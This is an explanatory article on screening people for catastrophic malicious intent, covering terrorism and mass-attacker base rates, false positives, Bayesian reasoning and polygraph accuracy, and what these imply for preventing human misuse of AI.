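# Screening individuals for catastrophic malicious intent: base rates, false positives and what they mean for preventing AI misuse

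## What screening for catastrophic intent involves

Screening for catastrophic malicious intent means examining many people to find the few who want to kill on a very large scale before they act. Security agencies do this when they search phone and travel records for terrorists. Nuclear laboratories screen their staff and job applicants, and AI companies now do something similar with their users. Their methods vary a good deal, but all three are looking for people who are so rare that even an accurate test will mostly pick out people who mean no harm.

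Catastrophic malicious intent is a person's settled aim to kill or harm people on a very large scale, whether or not the person currently has the means. This definition excludes passing rage and idle fantasy.

### Who the search is for

Screening usually targets lone actors, who plan and carry out attacks without direction or material help from a group. Groups can do more damage, but they give investigators more to find because members have to talk to each other and any of them may inform on the rest. Teams at MI5, Britain's domestic security service, now work mostly on individuals and small groups and less on large networks, according to Counter Terror Business' *MI5 director general gives annual threat update* (October 2025).

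Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, asked who would cause a global catastrophe if they had the means, and concluded that most terrorists would not. The Irish Republican Army wanted Northern Ireland and the Islamic State wanted to rule the Middle East, and neither could achieve its goal if everyone were dead. The remaining candidates are believers who think the world must end in order to be saved, radical ecologists who think humans must go extinct to save the biosphere, people who would end all life to end all suffering, and "idiosyncratic" killers, such as school shooters, who want to take as many others with them as they can. But Torres was considering extinction or permanent collapse, which are far more extreme than mass killing. A group with ordinary political aims may still want to kill thousands of people, so the argument rules out fewer people than it seems to.

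The known cases do not fit a single profile. The FBI's *Threat Management for the Lone Offender* describes three lethal attacks in the United States within about two weeks in 2009. All three attackers were American men acting alone, but their ideologies and targets differed. None of the attacks came close to a catastrophe. Much of what researchers know about catastrophic attackers therefore comes from studying other offenders, such as assassins, school shooters, spies and terrorists with smaller plans.

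### Intent, capability and act

Intent is what a person means to do, capability is what they could do given their skills, materials and access, and the act is the attack itself. A person may have intent or capability without the other, as with a virologist who means no harm or an angry recluse who lacks the means to cause it. Harm can also occur without intent, and even a perfect screen for malice would not reduce that risk. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident, which makes disaster within ten years about 99 per cent likely.

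Intent does not leave direct evidence that an investigator can check, as capability and acts do, so an examiner has to infer it from what people say and do. What people say is a poor guide, because many people who make threats do not pose one, and some people who pose a threat never make one (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995, *Threat Assessment*). Conduct is more informative, but *Reporting Criteria for Detecting Violent Intent*, in Police Chief Magazine, points out that most of the behaviour that leads up to an attack is legal, and that it suggests violent intent without proving it.

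A screen for intent must also predict what a person will do. Fein and colleagues describe violence as the end of a long process of disputes and failures, during which a person may move towards an attack or away from one. A judgment that is correct when made can therefore be wrong a few months later. It is also hard to check afterwards, because if the police intervene and no attack follows, they may not know whether the person would have carried one out.

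Intent can also produce capability. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. But intent and capability may tend to occur in different people. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that someone able to release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a stable career and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill lacks the skill or the discipline. He presents this pattern as likely but does not measure it, and he names exceptions, including Bruce Ivins, the American biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001.

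AI has made the question pressing because it could give people who have only the motive the ability as well. If a model lets one person do what once took a trained team, the need to recruit and learn holds attackers back less, and prevention depends more on knowing who that person is. It is unclear how far this has already happened. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to work through tasks that model the making of a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. But the models dated from mid-2025, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found from the transcripts that they had frequently given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models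 no longer make. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on biology tasks done at a computer. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists several real attacks and foiled plots whose planners used AI, with little evidence so far that it made them deadlier. Amodei himself raises the objection that most disturbed people would not have the patience for months of guided laboratory work. He thinks this offers little protection, because one person with both the motive and the ability to see an attack through would be enough.

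### Three ways of choosing whom to examine

Anyone designing a screen has to decide whom to screen. The widest option is to screen everyone in a population, such as all air passengers, all residents or all users of a service. Nobody has to come forward or arouse suspicion, and in principle the screen misses no one, but it also takes in many harmless people. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes how Welsh police scanned the faces of about 170,000 football fans in Cardiff in 2017 to find people they were looking for. The software flagged 2,470 people, and 2,297 of those matches were wrong. This was an easier task than looking for intent, because the police had a list of faces to match.

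Another choice is to examine only people whom someone has reported. In April 1993 John Salvi, a young man at an anti-abortion protest in Brookline, Massachusetts, praised the killer of an abortion doctor so angrily that the organiser mentioned him to a police officer. In December 1994, as Fein and colleagues recount, he allegedly shot seven people at two clinics in the town, killing two. The case shows that a bystander can notice the right person long before an attack, but not how often bystanders notice the wrong one, because nobody writes up the angry protesters who never attacked anyone. This approach also depends on someone seeing a warning sign and reporting it.

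The remaining option is to screen people who apply for a sensitive post or for access to something dangerous. Personnel reliability programmes do this for posts where one person could do great damage, and they keep checking people after they are appointed. Under trusted access, an AI company gives a dangerous capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Applicants expect questions, and screeners can ask them for documents and references. Someone wrongly refused loses a job or a tool, which is serious but less so than prison. This screening misses attackers who never apply and find another way.

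### Screening, threat assessment and criminal investigation

Strictly speaking, screening means testing people whom nobody has a particular reason to suspect, such as a whole population or a pool of applicants. Following up a report about someone is threat assessment, which means investigating and managing a person who has already come to notice through a threat or worrying behaviour. A criminal investigation starts from a crime and works back to whoever did it.

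An examiner can ask more precise questions when investigating a known crime than when screening employees or job applicants, as the US National Research Council's review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains. After a crime, the examiner can ask whether someone took a certain file home yesterday, and both of them know what a true answer would be. Employee screening has no specific event to ask about, so the examiner might ask whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and honest people may not be sure what counts. With job applicants, the examiner also has to guess at future conduct from past conduct of a different kind, such as the risk of spying from old drug use. The Council found that almost all the usable polygraph research used questions about specific events, and it refused to apply the accuracy figures from that research to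 screening. The same caution applies to using any test studied on past acts to predict future ones.

Threat assessment also considers what a person might do in future, but it works from their actual behaviour and doesn't need a firm prediction. *Evaluating Risk for Targeted Violence in Schools* (Reddy, Borum and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes predicting violence from preventing it. A prediction has to be right about whether a student will attack, but someone trying to prevent an attack can find the student a counsellor or a mentor, which does little harm if the student was never dangerous. Most threat assessment cases begin before any crime, according to the American research organisation CNA (2025). Schools can often handle such cases without the police.

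### Reading the results of a test

One small example is enough to define the few statistical terms needed to judge any screen. Suppose 1,000 people take a test for violent intent. Ten of them have it and 990 don't, and the test is right 90 per cent of the time for both groups.

| | Has the intent | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test flags the person** | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| **Test clears the person** | 1 | 891 | 892 |
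| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the screened population that has the condition over a stated period. The period matters because people form and drop intentions. In this example, the base rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test flags, here 9 out of 10. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, here 891 out of 990. Both are 90 per cent in this example, though in practice they usually differ. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, here 10 per cent.

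The 99 people in the top row who mean no harm are false positives. The one person who has the intent but passes the test is a false negative. Reddy and colleagues give a real example of how a false negative can arise. In 1975 the accepted profile of a presidential assassin was a slightly built, unemployed man between 20 and 40, born abroad, a loner with delusions. That year Sarah Jane Moore, an American-born accountant in her mid-forties with a full-time job and a son, shot at President Ford in San Francisco.

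Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are real cases. In the table it is 9 out of 108, or about 8 per cent. The false positive index expresses the same result as the number of false positives for each real case correctly flagged, which is 99 divided by 9, or 11. A flagged person is therefore about 92 per cent likely to be harmless, even though the test catches 90 per cent of attackers. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the test is right about 900 people out of 1,000, while clearing everybody without screening would be right about 990.

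Many tests produce a score instead of a yes or no, and whoever runs the test chooses the score at which someone is flagged. The AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well the scores separate real cases from non-cases, regardless of that threshold. It is the chance that a random real case scores above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even with a high AUC, catching more real cases means flagging more people wrongly. The National Research Council worked through an imaginary group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an AUC of 0.90, which is better than it believed the polygraph could do. A threshold low enough to catch 8 of the spies would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 39 loyal employees would let 8 of the 10 spies through, even though the test would classify more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly.

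The choice of whom to examine matters because it changes the base rate. Among a different 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the intent, the test in the table would flag 90 of those 100 and 90 others. A flagged person would then be as likely as not to have the intent, although the test has not improved. Doctors rely on this, as Scientific American explains. A positive result means more in a patient who comes in with a fever and a distinctive rash than in someone picked at random, because the disease is far more common among people with those symptoms. A report from a worried colleague can raise the base rate in the same way, provided that people who intend mass killing worry their colleagues more often than other people do.

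## Estimating how many such people there are

The example above assumed that 1 person in 100 had violent intent because that made the arithmetic easy. The real share is far smaller, and nobody can measure it directly. Researchers estimate it by counting visible events such as attacks, plots or arrests, and dividing by the number of people who might have been responsible.

Anyone estimating the number first has to define the event, the population and the period. "Terrorists in Britain" could mean people who attacked someone, people who planned to, or people who sent money to a group abroad. The population could be all residents or only adult men, and the period could be a year or a decade. These choices can change the estimate a hundredfold.

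### Sageman's estimate

Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, estimated the rate of what he calls global neojihadi terrorism, meaning violence in the West by people who claim to be fighting a worldwide jihad. Plaw (2017), in *Senior Fellow Marc Sageman’s Latest Book Reviewed on H-Net*, reports that Sageman found 66 plots or attacks involving 220 people in the ten years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, or 22 people a year. His sources were his own fieldwork, interviews with terrorists, court documents, classified records and the press. The West had roughly 700 million inhabitants, according to The Intercept's *Misunderstanding Terrorism* (2017), so the rate is about 3 per 100 million a year. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism’s Extremely Low Base Rate*, uses this figure to argue that any imperfect test for terrorists will flag mostly harmless people.

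The figure counts new terrorists each year, but a screener needs to know how many people have the intent on the day of screening. If a typical plotter stayed dangerous for five years before attacking, giving up or going to prison, there would be about 15 such people per 100 million at any one time.

Sageman left out people who gave only non-violent support, such as money. He also left out sting operations in which an undercover agent had developed the plot, because he thinks many sympathisers would never turn to violence without such an agent. His count does not cover other ideologies, or killers with no ideology. It also excludes the 11 September hijackers, who fall outside his period. Adding all 19 would raise the rate only from 3.1 to 3.4, although they killed almost 3,000 people, so the base rate of attackers is a poor measure of how much harm they do.

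Changing the population makes far more difference. About 25 million Muslims lived in the West, so the same 22 people a year amount to 88 per 100 million Muslims. Counting a broader set of events raises the rate again. Cato Unbound's *Getting the Threat Right* (2012) counts 192 people in the United States up to the end of 2011, including people charged with supporting a jihadist group or trying to join one abroad. Among several million American Muslims, that is 0.6 per 100,000 a year, or 600 per 100 million. This is about 200 times Sageman's main figure, but the two counts do not contradict each other because they cover different events and populations.

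Other researchers who asked a question closer to Sageman's got a similar answer. RAND, an American research organisation, found that over about 15 years, an average of 11 people a year carried out jihadist attacks in the United States or were arrested for plotting them. In a population of roughly 300 million, that is between 3 and 4 people per 100 million each year. But a rate from one decade may not hold in the next. In *The Future of Jihadism in Europe*, Hegghammer (2016) counted 29 well-documented plots in 2015 and most of 2016, compared with an earlier average of 12 every two years.

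### How other counts compare

The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (Institute for Economics & Peace, 2026), which has the newest figures for terrorists of all ideologies, lists 53 attacks in the West in 2025. That is 6 to 8 attacks per 100 million people, depending on which countries count as the West. Lone actors carried out 93 per cent of the fatal attacks of the past five years, so there were probably not many more attackers than attacks. In 2017 there were 176 attacks, more than three times as many as in 2025.

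The estimate also depends on the database. *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, an online analysis of the years 2010 to 2019, puts the Western rate at about one attack per 3 million people a year, or 33 per 100 million. It covers a more violent decade, but it also uses a different database, and compilers disagree about what counts as terrorism. Rates within the West range from about 60 attacks a year per million Northern Irish nationalists to fewer than 0.1 per million environmentalists.

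Mass public attackers are another reference class. The FBI counted 34 "active shooter" incidents in the United States in 2025, up from 24 the year before, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026). A lone man carried out each one, and 68 per cent were planned (*FBI Reports 42% Rise in Active Shooter Incidents in 2025* (2026)). Among about 340 million Americans, 34 attackers come to 10 per 100 million. Counting only the planned attacks lowers the rate to about 7, while dividing all 34 by the male population roughly doubles it to 20. The increase from 2024 may mean little, because chance alone can easily move totals of this size by five or six a year.

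The FBI's count of active shooter attacks excludes gang, drug and domestic shootings, among others. Riedman Report's *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report* points out that it also omits the attack on the Annunciation School in Minneapolis, the worst school shooting of the year. One missing case hardly changes the rate but matters a good deal to anyone studying the deadliest attackers. In *Mass Public Shootings in America—2025*, Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues (2026) complain that definitions differ between sources, and they have begun their own annual count.

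The people closest to the catastrophic case are those who have used or sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, lists 541 such people worldwide between 1932 and 2024. Of these, 416 pursued chemical agents and 245 pursued biological ones; some pursued both. Slightly over half of the biological group wanted toxins such as ricin, which do not spread from person to person. That is about six people a year in total, or roughly 0.1 per 100 million people per year. But 187 of them operated in the United States, where the rate was about seven times the world's. Binder thinks the main reason is that American courts publish more, so the world figure is probably much too low.

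The estimate also depends on whether it includes people with criminal rather than ideological motives. Of the 184 people in Binder's list who acted alone, 136 had criminal motives, such as a grudge against an employer, and only 27 had a known ideology. Terrorism databases usually leave out the criminal cases. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) describes about 400 incidents between 1990 and 2020 in which ideologically motivated people pursued chemical weapons, and notes that purely criminal uses are probably even more common.

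| What the count includes | Population and period | Rate per 100 million people a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, any ideology | The West, 2025 | 6 to 8 | Institute for Economics & Peace |
| Active shooter incidents | United States, 2025 | 10 | WaterISAC |
| Users and seekers of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | World, 1932–2024 | 0.1 | Binder |
| Terrorist attacks, any ideology | The West, 2010–2019 | 33 | *How big are risks from non-state actors?* |
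| Jihadist plotters and attackers | The West, 2001–2011 | 3 | Sageman |
| The same people | Muslims in the West, 2001–2011 | 88 | The Intercept |
| People facing jihadist charges of any kind | American Muslims, 2001–2011 | 600 | Cato Unbound |

Screen designers should start from the row that best matches the people they will screen and the act they want to prevent, though no row closely matches catastrophic intent. The 53 Western attacks of 2025 killed 57 people in total, and most of the attackers in the table were not trying to kill thousands.

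### When nothing has happened yet

Some events are so rare that none have been observed. Their rate may still be above zero, but a count of zero limits how high it can plausibly be.

If an event has a true rate of p, the chance of finding no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a researcher finds none, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Any higher rate would make finding none even less likely. For large n, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

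Binder's database of attacks by violent non-state groups and individuals lists 284 attacks or attempts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material between 1990 and 2024. Together they killed 546 people that he knows of, so none is known to have killed 1,000. The rule of three therefore gives an upper bound of 3/284, or about one attempt in 95, for attacks that deadly. Counting years instead of attempts, 35 years without such an attack give an upper bound of 3/35, or about one attack every 12 years. These are the highest rates that fit the record, and best guesses would be lower.

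Shorter periods without an attack are even weaker evidence. The same database records no attempted attack with a biological agent other than a toxin since 2011. Twelve years without one are still compatible with a rate of one every four years. An employer with 3,000 staff and no attacker among them in a year can only conclude that the yearly rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to Sageman's 3 per 100 million would take a year with no attacker among 100 million people.

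The rule also assumes that the rate stays the same, which may not hold when the technology is changing, and that someone would have noticed an event, though a failed attempt can pass for an accident.

### What attacks miss and what talk adds

Counts of completed attacks leave out people whom the authorities stopped. Between 2022 and 2025, Western security services foiled 68 per cent of known terrorist plots involving only adults and 97 per cent of those involving a minor, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace.

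Adding foiled plots to the count brings back Sageman's problem, since some of the plotters would never have acted. START (2017), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, studied foiled jihadist plots in the United States and attributed the foiling of 29 per cent mainly to informants and 36 per cent to surveillance. An informant may have discovered a plot already under way or helped to create one.

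Other people give up or choose an easier weapon. Binder knows of 32 abandoned plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by the Islamic State dropped a chemical plan, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to chemical weapons before the authorities stopped it. A database that recorded only the bomb plot would omit the cell's interest in chemical weapons.

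Incompetence can also hide how much harm an attacker intended. The two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 killed 13 people. They had also placed propane bombs in a cafeteria where 488 students were eating, but the bombs failed to explode. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) notes that all 488 could have died. The death toll therefore greatly understates the scale of the attack they planned. Nobody can count the people who have formed an intention but have told no one and not yet acted.

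Counting people who say they want to kill gives too high an estimate. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* puts the yearly rate of attacks in the low tens per million even among Muslims in Britain and the United States who thought suicide bombing was sometimes justified, so more than 99.99 per cent of them did not attack anyone in a given year.

Anonymous surveys cannot settle the matter either. For *The Base Rate Study* (2020), Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues asked 2,108 ordinary people about experiences and attitudes that researchers associate with extremism. They randomly assigned respondents to three groups. One group answered direct questions. The other two tested a technique meant to protect people who have something to hide. One of these groups saw lists of harmless statements, the other saw the same lists with a sensitive statement added to each, and respondents said only how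 many statements applied to them. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement. The technique produced lower figures than direct questions, so Clemmow and colleagues preferred to ask directly.

Surveys can measure common things like a grievance or a recent loss, but not something as rare as an intention to commit mass murder. If one respondent in 1,000 said yes by mistake or as a joke, the survey would show 100,000 would-be killers per 100 million people, which would hide a true figure of 3.

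### People who want to kill everyone

For the worst catastrophes, the relevant group is people who would kill everyone if they could, whom the philosopher Émile Torres calls omnicidal agents. In *Agential Risks*, Torres imagines a world in which every citizen has a doomsday button and asks who would press it. To aim at extinction, a person must want everyone else dead and be willing to die too. These conditions rule out most states and the political terrorists discussed earlier. Torres thinks people with private grudges may be the largest group of candidates, and suggests that the Columbine attackers would probably have pressed the button. This is speculation, because Torres has to assume that their hatred of their school could have spread to all of humanity.

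The estimate also depends on which aims are counted. Torres (2023) separates four in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war and causing human extinction. Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humans to die out, so he counts under the second aim but not the fourth. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to start an apocalyptic war, so it counts under the third.

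Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity, given the variety of people's beliefs, illnesses and misfortunes. The same assumption supports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for surveillance. A handful in 8 billion is about one in a billion. This reasoning makes it plausible that such people exist, but it doesn't establish whether there are a handful or a few thousand. Kallenborn and Ackerman are much less worried about organised groups, whose members would have to share the same extreme ideology. They judge the chance of terrorists causing an existential catastrophe in the near to medium term to be extremely low. Past terrorists who wanted to cause one were far from able to do so.

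Torres has catalogued people who voiced a wish for human extinction. Simon Knutsson objected that such a list leaves out anyone who may want to kill everyone but has kept quiet about it. The list can also include people who would never act. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself by pressing a button if it meant that millions would die, an alarming statement that doesn't describe an actual plan.

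A different objection is that a focus on murderous individuals may be misplaced. The researcher Luke Kemp uses the term "Agents of Doom" for those who would bear most responsibility for a global catastrophe, whatever they had intended. *Who shapes global risk?*, an overview of this literature, notes that the power to influence such events usually lies with very few groups. Torres accepts that both these agents and omnicidal individuals need attention. If Kemp is right, even an accurate count of omnicidal individuals would measure only part of the danger.

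### Would easier means create more attackers?

All these rates come from a world in which killing thousands of people is hard. If it became easier, people who already want to kill might switch from knives and cars to deadlier methods, and others might form the intention because it had become realistic. Anyone forecasting AI-enabled attacks has to make assumptions about both effects, and there is little direct evidence on either.

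Some evidence supports the first possibility. In *An Army of One*, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) found that lone actors and small independent cells largely matched their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ambitions to their abilities. If so, their ambitions may grow as their abilities do. The 12 plots that switched from unconventional to conventional weapons also support this, since at least some of the plotters might have kept to their original plan if it had been easier. Kallenborn and Ackerman expect biotechnology to keep lowering the skill required, and mention a fairly small Canadian company that synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in 2017.

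Ordinary people have long been able to get poison, but few have used it for mass murder. Binder identifies 12 individuals whose attacks each killed five or more people, 203 in total, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. All 12 had criminal motives. Ideologically motivated events have generally declined since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten, although access to technical knowledge has grown. The jihadist surge that Hegghammer describes came as thousands of Europeans were leaving to fight in Syria, which suggests that the numbers can depend more on motives than on weapons.

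This evidence makes it seem unlikely that many new attackers would appear, but it is about weapons that kill dozens at most. A weapon that could kill millions might appeal to different people. Even if it attracted no new attackers, a tenfold rise in the share of attempts that succeed would mean ten times as many successful attacks.

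## Working out what a positive result means

With an estimate of the base rate, even a rough one, a screener can work out how likely a flagged person is to be a real case. The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, which takes its name from an eighteenth-century English statistician, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Odds compare real cases with everyone else, so a base rate of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a result occurs among real cases as among others. For a positive result, it equals the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate.

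In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the likelihood ratio is 90 per cent divided by 10 per cent, or 9. Multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, so one in 12 flagged people has the intent, as the table showed.

The formula comes from counting the people the test flags. If b is the base rate, correctly flagged cases are a fraction b × sensitivity of the population, and false positives are a fraction (1 − b) × the false positive rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds after a positive result. The same method works for negative results. The test clears 10 per cent of real cases and 90 per cent of others, which gives a likelihood ratio of one ninth. A cleared person's odds therefore fall from 1:99 to 1:891.

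This calculation needs both the sensitivity and the false positive rate, but reports about a test often give a single figure for "accuracy". FAST, an American programme for spotting would-be terrorists at airports, reportedly scored 70 per cent in its first field tests. An essay quoted in Bruce Schneier's *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2012) points out that this figure is ambiguous. If FAST correctly classified 70 per cent of terrorists and 70 per cent of other people, its likelihood ratio was only 2.3. If it flagged 70 per cent of terrorists, nobody can work out the ratio without knowing what proportion of other people it flagged. Researchers need data on both groups, which is why Clemmow and colleagues compared their survey of the public with information on 125 lone-actor terrorists.

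### A common mistake

*Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) brought the base-rate problem into psychological testing. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had noticed that fellow psychologists confused a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. A psychologist who knew that most patients with a disorder showed a certain sign would assume that most people with the sign had the disorder.

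A puzzle by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky shows how easy the mistake is. Sageman (2023) retells it for an American court in *Expert Report of Marc Sageman*. In a city where 85 per cent of cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue, a witness to a night-time accident says the cab was blue. Tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. The odds of a blue cab before the testimony were 15 to 85, and the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. Multiplying the two gives odds of 60 to 85, or a 41 per cent chance that the cab was blue. Most people put the chance at 80 per cent.

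Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than going by the base rate alone. When real cases are rare, flagging people produces fewer errors than clearing everyone only if a flagged person is more likely than not to be a real case. This demanding standard treats all errors as equally serious. But missing a mass killer is much worse than interviewing someone needlessly, so a full judgment has to consider how much harm each kind of error does as well as how many errors there are.

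### The polygraph among employees and suspects

The odds form also explains the results of the National Research Council's hypothetical test, which has an AUC of 0.90 and is given to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. Before testing, the odds that an employee is a spy are 1 to 999. At the lower threshold, the test flags 80 per cent of the spies and 16 per cent of the loyal employees, so the likelihood ratio is 5. A positive result therefore raises the odds to about 1 to 200, which means the test flags roughly 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches.

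The Council calls this a "suspicious" threshold because the examiners flag people on fairly weak signs. With a "friendly" threshold, they flag only people with very strong signs, in this example 2 spies and 39 loyal employees. The likelihood ratio rises to 51, and the odds that a flagged person is a spy rise to about 1 to 20. A positive result is therefore much stronger evidence, but most of the spies pass.

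The Council then imagined giving the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty.

| Group | Threshold | Odds before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Suspicious | 1 to 999 | 5 | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |
| Employees | Friendly | 1 to 999 | 51 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Suspects | Suspicious | 1 to 1 | 5 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
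| Suspects | Friendly | 1 to 1 | 51 | 51 to 1 | 98% |

A detective and a security officer could therefore use the same machine with equal skill and reach opposite views of it, because most people who failed the detective's test would be guilty, but almost none who failed the security officer's would be.

The Council inferred from the low failure rates at several federal agencies that they were using friendly thresholds. The Department of Defense reported that 290 of the 8,784 people it examined, about 3 per cent, had shown a significant response or given substantive information. A test that flags 3 per cent of people would catch 25 per cent of spies if its AUC were 0.80, and 48 per cent if its AUC were 0.90, which the Council thought too optimistic. The Council judged that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, would probably have escaped detection even if he had taken three such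 tests in 15 years.

A friendly threshold may still have some use, because employees who fear the test may decide not to spy, or may confess during it. The National Research Council thought these effects likely, but they depend on people believing that the polygraph works rather than on its accuracy. The council knew of no evidence that people confess more readily during a real polygraph test than when attached to an inactive machine they believe is a polygraph.

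Passing the test only slightly lowers the probability that someone is a spy. At the friendly threshold, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or about 1 in 1,245, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. The Council met many officials who believed that passing cleared a person of suspicion, and it warned that they might relax other precautions as a result.

### Why the base rate matters most

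Making the polygraph more accurate would reduce false positives less than changing the threshold or the base rate. With 1 spy per 1,000 employees and a threshold that catches 80 per cent of spies, the National Research Council calculated at least 741 false positives per spy caught for an AUC of 0.60, 634 for 0.70, 452 for 0.80 and 208 for 0.90. Guessing would produce 999. Raising the AUC from 0.60 to 0.90 would be a remarkable technical achievement, but it would reduce the false positive index by a factor of less than four. Moving from the suspicious threshold to the friendly one reduces it about tenfold but misses most spies. Changing the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 reduces it about a thousandfold.

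A positive result changes the odds only through the test's likelihood ratio. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless people cannot have a likelihood ratio above 100. The base rate has no comparable lower limit, and for mass killers it may be one in many millions. Lowering the false positive rate also helps more than raising sensitivity. Doubling sensitivity from 50 to 100 per cent only doubles the likelihood ratio, while cutting the false positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent multiplies it by ten.

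### A nearly perfect test for terrorists

The problem is much worse at Sageman's rate of 3 new jihadist terrorists per 100 million people a year. If 100 million people took a test that was 99 per cent sensitive and 99 per cent specific, it would flag 2.97 of the 3 terrorists on average, along with about 1 million other people, or about 337,000 false positives for each terrorist flagged.

The odds form gives the same answer. Multiplying the odds before the test, 1 to 33.3 million, by the likelihood ratio, 99 divided by 1, gives odds of 1 to 337,000. If everyone who tested positive took another such test, and the tests were independent, each new positive result would multiply the odds by 99 again.

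| Positive results in a row | Odds that the person is a real case |
|---|---|
| None | 1 to 33 million |
| One | 1 to 337,000 |
| Two | 1 to 3,400 |
| Three | 1 to 34 |
| Four | 2.9 to 1 |

A flagged person is more likely than not to be a terrorist only after four tests, when the chance is about 74 per cent. By then the screeners would have flagged about three terrorists and one other person out of 100 million.

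The number of positive results needed to make guilt more likely than not depends on the base rate, which is uncertain. If each plotter stays dangerous for five years, there would be 15 per 100 million people. One test would then produce about 67,000 false positives per real case, and four positive results would still be needed. In his expert report, Sageman calculated a lower rate for the United States from 49 Islamist terrorists over 20 years in a country of about 330 million, or one per 134.7 million people a year. At this rate, a single test produces about 1.4 million false positives per terrorist, and even four positive results leave the chance of guilt at about 42 per cent.

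The same test would work well for a common trait. In *Entries Tagged "base rate"*, Schneier supposes that 4 per cent of people are sociopaths and calculates that a positive result from a 99 per cent accurate test would be right about 80 per cent of the time.

No real test for terrorists comes close to this accuracy. Sageman calls such accuracy "basically unheard of in the social sciences". The review *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (2025) found a fairly strong link between past attacks and scores on the TRAP-18, a checklist for assessing possible lone terrorists. But the results varied widely, and every study looked back at people whose history was already known.

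### Why repeated tests disappoint

The four-test calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a harmless person who fails one test is no more likely than any other harmless person to fail the next, and that the same holds among people who do intend catastrophic harm. If the tests are not independent, a screener cannot simply multiply the likelihood ratios.

Harmless people usually fail a test for a reason, and that reason often still applies when they take another. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react to a polygraph much as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. Someone who fails because they are anxious about being accused will probably be more anxious the next time. Similarly, with written checks, a historian of terrorism who fails one for reading extremist material will fail any other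 that relies on reading habits.

Even partial dependence between the tests makes the second one much less useful. Suppose that half of the harmless people who fail the first 99 per cent test also fail the second, instead of 1 in 100. The second test then has a likelihood ratio of about 2 instead of 99, and it reduces the false positives from 337,000 per real case to about 170,000. If the tests were independent, it would reduce them to 3,400. A second test that always gave the same result as the first would remove none.

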